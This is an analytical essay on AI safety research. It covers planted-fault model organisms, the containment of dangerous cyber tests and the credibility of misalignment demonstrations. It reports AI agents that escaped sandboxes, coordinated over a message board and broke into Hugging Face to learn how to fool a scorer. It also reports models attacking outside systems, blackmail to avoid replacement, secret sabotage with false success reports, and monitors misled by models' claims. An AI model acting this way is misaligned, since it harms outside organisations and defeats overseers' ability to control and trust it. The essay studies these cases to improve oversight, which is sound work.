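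*AuditBench* followed this advice, and its results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The best tool exposed more than 80 per cent of the behaviours learned from documents. It helped much less with those learned from conversations, and hardly at all when the model had also had the more effective training to hide the behaviour. The Llama copy of Anthropic's model is another example, because it had the same objective and only the training differed. Planting a fault in several ways therefore reveals which findings depend on the method, as the proposal intended. But it has not yet produced many findings that hold across methods, and nobody knows which method most closely resembles the way faults arise naturally.

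Planted faults can also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 specimens based on models with one to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each specimen and the model it was made from the same random web text and compared their internal activity. The difference often revealed what the specimen had learned. For a specimen trained on false facts about baking, for instance, the difference was related to baking even when the text was about other things. An AI investigator that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the specimen, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

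Deliberately training a fault into a model can leave traces that might be absent if the fault had emerged from long and varied training. A detection tool could therefore do well on models built for study and fail on a real product. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The researchers could not rule out other side effects.

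A badly made model can also make a good tool look useless. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 publicly available models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a scale where the original model scores 100 per cent, these models scored 85.7 per cent for conversation and 46.7 per cent for how natural their reasoning looked. When the researchers trained the same rules into models with a gentler method, one common tool for reading a model's internal activity got better at recovering the rules, especially in the models whose general ability had improved most.

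Wang and colleagues also found that mixing in ordinary conversations, a remedy for the telltale traces, could itself make a specimen worse at conversation. They suggest blending the altered model with the original:

parameters of the specimen = (1 − q) × original parameters + q × altered parameters

The specimen has the full fault and all the damage when q is 1, and is the original model when q is 0. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the fault but removes most of the damage.

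This remedy assumes that a realistic faulty model differs from the original only in its fault. That is reasonable for a narrow bias, but less so for a fault that changes a model's character. In emergent misalignment, one kind of bad training can alter behaviour across many subjects, so a faulty model without those wider changes might be less realistic than one with them.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing a fault that ordinary training could plausibly produce. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for the young and low doses for Asian patients. A hospital's model could pick up biases like these from its training data, so finding the planted ones is a fairly realistic test of a detection tool. Researchers can't check in the same way whether a model trained to have a secret long-term goal is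 realistic, because nobody has a confirmed natural example to compare it with.

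## Keeping a dangerous test contained

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, already have rules for containing a dangerous test. Before the test, the company gives them written permission that lists the only systems they may attack and usually the methods and dates allowed. If the testers cause damage or find they have strayed into other systems, they have to stop and tell the company.

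The client can give permission only for what it controls. A bank can let testers attack its own servers, but not those of the firm that runs its payroll, even if the two networks are connected. Attacking the payroll firm's servers without its consent would be a break-in, and in most countries a crime. Likewise, an AI company that tests a model's hacking skills can permit attacks only on systems it controls.

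Human testers mostly follow these rules because they understand them and could lose their livelihood by breaking them. A model faces no such penalty, so an AI company has to enforce the test's scope with technical controls and have somebody ready to stop the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, a model has to attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The models tested included the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Most of the trouble came from the research model. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the usual filters.

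Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that neither model was a helpful-only version or a model organism. The models broke into another company even though OpenAI had made them more dangerous in about the mildest way available.

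OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in its own sandbox. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from a shared service inside OpenAI. About 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages there, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some also got onto the internet. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers.

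OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. After discovering that agents had taken control of it, staff rebuilt it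 and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, after finding credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen. In its first account, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alarm on 19 July, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

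The attack had also faded without OpenAI deciding to stop it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

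ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to learn how it did this from records of other test runs on Hugging Face.

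OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

Which explanation is right affects how a test should be designed. OpenAI could have prevented the behavior by keeping the answers off the internet if the agents were only looking for answers, but that would not have been enough if they were trying to fool a scorer. Testers also need to remove impossible tasks, or give credit to a model that correctly reports one.

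The evidence about motive has limits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

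### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also got into other people's systems. An outside partner had built all the tests involved. Claude's prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The table compares these incidents with OpenAI's.

| Model under test | Safeguards | Network | Harm to outsiders | Public disclosure |
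|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Filters off, refusals reduced | No direct internet access, but agents got out | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of four accounts elsewhere | Eight days after the last of the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Cyber safeguards off | Connected by mistake | Fifteen systems installed its malicious software, and it entered a security company's database | 30 July |
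| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Cyber safeguards off | Connected by mistake | It copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | 30 July |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Cyber safeguards off | Connected by mistake | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber safeguards off | Connected by mistake | It broke into outside systems | At least seven months after the incident in January |

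The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Those two might never have found out without the search.

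None of the prompts in Anthropic's tests specified which systems were in scope, which is a mistake by the standards of penetration testing. This probably made a difference with Opus 4.7, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

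Clearer information did less to restrain Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the test with clearer evidence, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unmistakable. The internal research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on attacking.

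The early version of Opus 4.6 raises a different problem, because nobody had given it a working way to stop. It tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. A human tester with doubts can stop working and call the client.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. The evidence about motive in the Hugging Face case calls for the same caution, because it also consists largely of what agents wrote.

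These cases come from companies that went looking after an accident and published what they found, so they are not a random sample of AI tests. All of Anthropic's come from tests built by one partner. One would also expect the most trouble in hacking tests with the safeguards off. AISI's incident report of August 2026 counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, whereas Anthropic's first review found that about one run in 23,500 got into an outside system. The two figures measure different things, since an unsanctioned action need not involve anyone else's computer. A developer can't simply use either one as the accident probability in a break-even estimate.

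Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts, and the company found the January incident only in August, while preparing records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic, though many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and we can't infer anything from it about companies that have not searched.

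### The argument over the word "rogue"

Many news organisations reported that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the term. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she said that people who talk about "rogue" AI or a loss of human control fail to distinguish autonomy from a faulty reward function (a badly designed measure of success). She said the AI was working on a task "it was directed and given access to do", and that very few people understand the limitations of sandboxes.

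Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, took nearly the opposite view. He pointed out that no malicious person had used the AI to do harm, and concluded that "the AI itself was the attacker". But Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do.

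Khlaaf is right that nobody has found a hidden ambition behind the attack. The agents wanted to pass a test, and OpenAI had given many of them tasks they could not complete honestly. But it's hard to say they had been "given access" to Hugging Face, because OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and the instructions limited them to one flaw in one program. Some agents carried on after writing that the attack was arguably unauthorised, while others called it unethical and refused to join in.

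How people describe an incident can affect what the company fixes. Talk of a rogue model may lead them to overlook the staff who decided not to stop the test on 27 June. But if they blame only the test, the company may fix its sandbox and keep a model that will attack strangers when the next sandbox fails. In its assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them, but also that Claude should have behaved well when the isolation failed.

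### Containment and its cost to realism

Testers have to set up containment before they know what the model can do, so they can easily make it too weak. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents turned out to be more capable than it had expected. Most ways of strengthening containment also make the test less realistic.

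The simplest method is to run the test on machines with no connection to anything else, as the University of Calgary did with its students' viruses. But if the model can't download files or use a browser, its score may understate the danger. Testers can restore some realism by copying software and documents onto the machines beforehand. CSIS accepts that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks, and says that after the recent failures testers should not try to make them do so. It asks testers to disclose these limitations along with the scores.

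Cutting a model's network connection can also give the model a reason to look for a way out. In May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. After a long search for alternatives, the agent tried to attack the shared software service. Testers who cut the connection should therefore check that every task can be done without it.

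A sandbox with no internet connection of its own gives little protection if it can reach another system that has one. OpenAI now bars high-risk work from accessing the internet directly or indirectly, though it still allows saved web pages where a task needs them. It also puts this work behind two separate layers of network control, so an agent has to defeat both to reach the internet.

Testers can also build an imitation of the internet, as AISI did for its September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra. But as with any simulation, the model may notice that it is fake and behave differently than it would towards real targets.

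Anthropic met this difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30 per cent. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet they might avoid doing harm, or they might persuade themselves that it too was simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic is therefore rightly cautious about taking the lower figure as proof of improvement.

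If testers tell a model that everything around it is simulated and the sandbox then fails, the model has a reason to dismiss signs that its targets are real. It seems safer to name the systems the model may attack and tell it to leave everything else alone, whether or not it looks real. This makes a test of skill only slightly less realistic, but it would spoil a test of whether the model respects unstated limits.

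Testers can also leave some ordinary safeguards in place. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its agents tampered with infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and supporting software that customers get. A real attacker would remove those instructions, so a developer measuring the most a model can do has a reason to remove them too. But the developer could keep an instruction to stay within bounds while switching off a filter that blocks all hacking, then check on a few tightly isolated tasks whether the instruction lowers the score.

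Monitoring the test as it happens reduces its realism much less. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not used them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the people on call let the test continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An hour might have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator access across several clusters. An hour would be too slow for a model that had started deleting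 records, so the most dangerous actions need an automatic block. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

A monitor in a hacking test also has to distinguish permitted from forbidden hacking, which it can do only if the testers have defined the scope. The model being tested may also mislead it. Anthropic tried its new monitors on records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because they treated its claim that everything was simulated as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. An alarm that sounds whenever a test machine contacts an outside address would be harder to mislead, since it doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

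The number of agents matters too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and the agents that reasoned the most were the most likely to join the message board. Testers could start with a small batch and read the results before launching more. That would take longer and might miss behaviour that appears only when many agents run together, but they might find a broken task or an open connection while few agents could exploit it.

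A model also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to stay within their permissions even if they find exposed credentials. Letting a model stop may lower its scores, because it may abandon hard tasks that it could have completed. Testers can estimate this effect by including hard tasks they know are solvable and counting how often the model quits.

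Protecting the model's weights does not affect a test's realism, but it takes more than locking away one file. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the research model's family by 23 July and secured the weights. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed because hardly anyone used it. A company that keeps dangerous variants therefore needs a complete list of the copies before anything goes wrong. Strict protection can also slow an investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

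Checks on staff can reduce misuse by insiders, which a sandbox does not address. Transformer warns that a malicious employee could use an unrestricted model to mount a cyberattack, or help a foreign government obtain the model's weights. Only a small number of people at OpenAI used the research model, which reduced the risk from insiders but did not restrain the agents. Limits on access matter most for models that have lost their refusals or gained a harmful skill. A company could borrow Calgary's rule that two people must log in together. This would be tedious for routine tests, but reasonable for the few models that could do serious damage if misused.

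### What the companies paused and changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes significant costs and delays to research. At that time the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards.

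OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools. Before the incident, OpenAI mostly monitored models that its staff used for coding and left much of its research work unmonitored.

Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its search and noticed possible internet access. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training and made organisational changes. Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring, and METR is investigating the incidents independently. Outside partners must now meet set requirements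 before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also added a test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope, which it had not tried before the incidents.

How a company restarts its tests matters as much as how quickly it stops them. OpenAI had also paused some tests after the outage in early July, but it restarted them within days, once it closed the holes it knew about. It had not asked why its agents were looking for holes, and they soon found others. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has decided separately for each kind of work whether to resume it and under what restrictions. It has also been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who must approve a restart.

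## Demonstrations meant to warn the public

The break-in at Hugging Face was an effective warning about AI agents, but it came only after they had attacked a real company. In its 2023 proposal for model organisms, Anthropic argued that researchers should produce such warnings earlier, in the laboratory.

### The case for raising an alarm

According to *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, if misalignment turns out to be a serious problem, dealing with it will require a lot from AI companies and governments. They might have to pause work on larger models, or give up the most powerful training methods for safer ones. These steps become more expensive as models become more valuable, and a company that takes them alone may lose business to its rivals. If everyone accepted strong evidence of misalignment, each company would have more reason to expect the others to act too.

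The proposal's example is the Montreal Protocol, which was much easier for governments to agree on because scientists agreed that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. (The proposal calls the chemicals hydrofluorocarbons, but chlorofluorocarbons were mainly responsible.) To get similar agreement about AI, researchers would demonstrate each ingredient of an AI takeover separately, such as a harmful goal or the ability to deceive, and then combine them in one demonstration. If the problem proved serious and hard to fix, the combined demonstration could serve as a warning. The proposal also urged speed, because companies and governments had begun to talk about AI safety and the subject might soon become politically divisive.

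The ozone example is a good argument for scientific consensus but a weaker one for staged demonstrations. Scientists measured the loss of ozone in the atmosphere itself, so nobody could object that they had caused it. A sceptic can make that objection when researchers have trained a fault into a model, and such faults rank lowest on the proposal's own scale of realism.

### Would anyone believe a failure?

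The proposal also claims that the world is safer whether such demonstrations succeed or fail. If researchers find it easy to produce dangerous behaviour, they gain evidence for a warning and models to test remedies on. If they find it very hard, misalignment is probably less of a problem than they feared, and coordination matters less.

It is reasonable to treat a successful demonstration as evidence of a real danger if people also hear about the failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audience thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some fault would arise easily in real products. If it would, a team that tries to demonstrate the fault has a 90 per cent chance of success. If it would not, the team still has a 30 per cent chance, because researchers can steer a model towards the result they want. One success should then raise the audience's estimate from 50 to 75 per cent, and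 one failure should lower it to 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose that ten teams try independently and only successes are published. Even if the fault would not arise easily in real products, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. On hearing of a success, an audience that knew this would raise its estimate that the fault arises easily to only about 51 per cent. An audience that thought there was only one attempt would raise it to 75 per cent, and would be misled even though every detail of the demonstration was genuine.

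Researchers sometimes publish their failures, and people sometimes believe them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an example from the 1970s, when several teams thought they were teaching apes to use language. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded all of Nim's sessions with his trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. Terrace published his result, and funders withdrew from the whole field. Publishing the failure corrected a mistake, but the loss of funding shows why researchers might hesitate to publish one.

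A failed AI demonstration would be easier to dismiss than Terrace's result. The 2023 proposal concedes that a model already good at deception might evade the tests, so anyone worried beforehand could take a failure as a sign that the model had deceived the testers. The claim that the world gains whether a demonstration succeeds or fails therefore holds only if researchers report their failures and say in advance what would count as one.

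### The truck that NBC prepared to burn

In November 1992 the American television programme Dateline NBC broadcast a 15-minute report on pickup trucks that General Motors (GM) had built between 1973 and 1987. The trucks' fuel tanks were outside the frame, and critics said this made the trucks likely to burn when another vehicle hit them from the side. According to *Communications and Media Law*, a legal commentary, most of the report made a very strong case. But the producers had also spent $4,200 to crash two trucks, and 55 seconds of the programme showed the result, including a truck in flames.

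The consultants who ran the crashes had attached model-rocket engines to the truck to make sparks. They had also filled the tank to the top and closed it with a non-original cap, which came off on impact. The programme called the crashes "unscientific demonstrations" but did not mention the rocket engines. The consultants maintained that a broken headlamp had started the fire, while GM said that the rockets had. GM also calculated that the cars hit the trucks at 39 and 47 miles an hour, not 30 and 40 as the programme reported.

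NBC later asked two outside lawyers to investigate, and the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Crash Has Impact on Viewers* summarises their findings. The first crash caused a small, brief fire and the second caused none. The producers showed the crashes in reverse order, so that the film ended with the fire, and used several camera angles that made it look bigger. The lawyers did not think the team had set out to falsify anything. Throughout production, the team had assumed the programme would mention the igniters. But filming a fire had mattered to the team at least as much as proving the trucks were defective.

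The rigging came to light because other people had seen the crashes. The American magazine Reason (1993) reports that a reader tipped off Pete Pesterre, the editor of Popular Hot Rodding, who tracked down firefighters who had been there and contacted GM's lawyers. NBC had told GM that the trucks had been junked. *GM Charges NBC Rigged Test Crash* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that GM searched local junkyards, found the trucks, and discovered a used rocket cartridge in one of them. GM sued the following February. According to *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit* (Los Angeles Times), NBC defended its report that day and apologised on air the next evening. The president of NBC News and three producers resigned.

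The concern about the trucks still had some basis. In October 1994 the US transport secretary made an initial decision that they had a safety defect. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation; Public Proceeding Scheduled* (1994), a notice from the national road safety regulator, reports that, for the same number of registered trucks, people in GM pickups died in side-impact crashes involving fire 2.8 times as often as people in Ford pickups. Laboratory tests also crashed Fords, which Dateline had not done, and in some comparable crashes GM tanks leaked and Ford tanks did not.

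The regulator's technical staff disagreed with the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Drop Recall Probe of GM Trucks* (1994) reports that the staff found that the GM trucks had a higher risk of fatal fires than similar trucks, but not an unreasonable risk compared with all cars and trucks. In December the government dropped the case in return for GM spending about $51 million on safety programmes. It later cancelled the initial decision "for procedural reasons", according to NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995), so there was never a final ruling.

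The rigged crash seems to have damaged NBC more than it damaged concern about the trucks' safety. The Holmes Report (1993), a public relations publication, quotes the head of one firm who admired how GM had got people talking about television ethics instead of truck design. But attention soon returned to the trucks, and two months after NBC's apology the regulator asked GM to recall them. It could do this because it had years of accident records that did not depend on NBC's film. Most of the dangers that AI demonstrations warn about have no comparable records, so a discredited demonstration could do more harm to the case for taking those dangers seriously.

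### The blackmail experiment

The best-known AI demonstration is the blackmail experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025 with an unmodified model, Claude Opus 4. The model read invented emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the company's report: "In these scenarios, Claude Opus 4 will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". The model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs.

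Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that each model managed email for a simulated company and could send messages without human approval. Besides the blackmail, Fortune (2025) reported that in another scenario most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

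As Summerfield and colleagues point out, Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. When Anthropic removed the threats to the models and their goals, nearly all the harmful behaviour disappeared. The 84 per cent therefore measures how often one model chose blackmail in a scenario that strongly favoured it, and doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

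Headlines left out much of this. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84 per cent figure in its headline but left out the words "in these scenarios", so someone who read only the headline could have taken the figure as a forecast. The Decoder described the set-up, but added that the model had acted "on its own, without being prompted to act maliciously". Nobody told the model to blackmail the engineer, but the researchers had supplied the secret, the threat and a reason to combine them. Fortune did report that models at the time were not in a position to do such things in reality.

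Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario, but it did so in about 7 per cent of runs when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

Anthropic got worldwide attention with unmodified models. Anyone who wants to build a more dangerous model as a warning should have to explain what it would add, especially because the public could more easily dismiss the result.

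### A search for failures

A year later, Anthropic and several outside researchers published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes four kinds of misconduct by models from six companies, again in simulations. The researchers wrote scenarios in which a failure would do harm, had an AI auditor play the people and systems around the model, and read the transcripts for compelling examples. They warn that they deliberately searched for interesting failures, and that many scenarios contain details tailored to the models they were working with at the time.

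After finding an example, they ran the scenario 20 times with each model and had another model classify the results. The table covers the three scenarios they tested this way.

| Scenario | What counted | Highest result | Models that never did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research agent objects to an experiment | Secretly changing the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | 10 of 12 |
| A company founder hides a payment to himself | Tampering with company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 runs | 2 of 13 |
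| An AI company misreports a safety result | Sending confidential information outside without permission | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | 6 of 13 |

In the most striking story from the third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 coached a whistleblower. It could not contact outsiders itself, so it gave a hesitant employee documents and helped her write a question for a chat channel that researchers at other organisations also read. Opus 4.5 still scored zero, because the study counted only cases in which a model itself disclosed information. The study's researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching, so they did not estimate how often a model would do it.

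In the fourth part of the study, a better-controlled experiment, a model had to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had always refused, for example to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts when told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals away. When the researchers reversed the consequence and left the transcripts unchanged, it was wrong in only 16.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the stated consequence affected the label. It does not show that Claude models are worse judges than others, because the researchers had chosen refusals on subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important.

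### What the critics object to

Summerfield and his co-authors work at AISI, which runs tests of this kind itself. In 2025 they thought that much of the research on whether AI systems might scheme against people was repeating the mistakes of the ape-language projects. They say they want better evidence because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

One mistake in ape-language research was to rely on anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. A similar anecdote in AI is that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him that it was blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model.

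Some studies also lacked controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and concluded that evaluators should worry about models hiding their abilities. The result was equally consistent with models following instructions. A study of cheating at chess, co-written by Palisade's Dmitrii Volkov, counted unexpected moves as hacks, though they might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

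Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that much of the alarm comes from frightening cover stories. A model told both to finish a task and to allow itself to be shut down has conflicting instructions, and if it wavers, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. They suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while letting it learn that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result may reflect conflicting instructions more than self-preservation.

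One reply is that a single example is enough to prove that something can happen, and with a catastrophic risk that may be all a government needs to know. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but say that researchers must repeat them to distinguish a tendency from an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, but one who does it all afternoon is probably cheating. This seems right for an experiment that is easy to rerun. They also accept some loss of rigour for speed, since models improve every few months, but in 2025 they thought the field was giving up too much.

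Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, a role that is no evidence of how he behaves at home. The comparison is less reassuring for a model that can send emails, because a real blackmail message does the same harm whether or not its sender was playing a part. Some of this behaviour has now occurred outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Such cases support the general concern, but they don't correct the flaws in a badly designed study.

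A harsher charge is that companies use frightening results to market their products as powerful, or to lobby for rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Summerfield and colleagues do not make this charge. They think most safety researchers are sincerely worried, and that this worry can lead people to read too much into a result, particularly in a small community whose members share the same expectations.

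Companies do have an interest in how such results look. An 84 per cent blackmail rate seems unlikely to help sell an office assistant, but Anthropic also emphasised that its competitors' models had the same problem. In the 2026 study, competitors' models had the worst results for secret sabotage and for tampering with records, while Anthropic's own did worst in the judging experiment. These results don't establish the company's motives. GM made a similar accusation against NBC's consultants, some of whom testified in lawsuits about car safety, but GM had far more money at stake. Physical evidence and eyewitnesses settled the argument about the crash. For AI demonstrations, the equivalent is to publish enough for a suspicious outsider to check the result.

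### What an honest demonstration discloses

People who present a demonstration should first disclose how much of it they set up. NBC's igniters may not have started the fire, but viewers needed to know about them to judge what they saw. For an AI model, the set-up includes any special training, the instructions, the invented background and the alternatives the researchers ruled out.

Teams should also report how many times they ran the chosen scenario and how many other scenarios they tried and abandoned, since a team that tries 50 scenarios will probably find something alarming in one of them.

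Researchers can find out what caused the behaviour by running a comparison in which they remove the threat, reverse the consequence or replace a sinister subject with a harmless one, and keep everything else the same. The regulator's comparison of GM and Ford trucks was better evidence that the position of the fuel tank mattered than any film of a burning GM truck could have been.

Presenters should state in writing, before they start, what would count as a negative result. The Dateline team wanted to know whether two trucks would explode in a side impact. Neither did, and the faster crash caused no fire, but the team had not decided beforehand what result would make it drop the film.

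These disclosures have to be in the video or the first sentence of the announcement, because few viewers will read an appendix. CSIS wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop common templates for reporting misaligned behaviour, and these four items would be a sensible start.

The sabotage scenario in the 2026 study is a useful case to check against the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to train a model in a way that might remove the model's ability to withdraw consent. In the first transcript Lynch and colleagues present, Gemini secretly replaced a file so that the training had no real effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It disclosed the replacement only when the project leader questioned it directly.

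Lynch and colleagues describe the scenario in detail and have published all 240 transcripts. In the message history they invented, Gemini had already objected to the experiment twice and lost some of its posting rights as a result. Gemini may therefore have been continuing a character's story that the researchers had begun.

The team also reports every run of the final scenario. A model that made secret changes in 11 of 20 runs could have a true rate of doing so between about 34 and 74 per cent, and one that made none in 20 could still have a rate as high as 16 per cent. But the team does not state in the main text how many other scenarios it tried and dropped.

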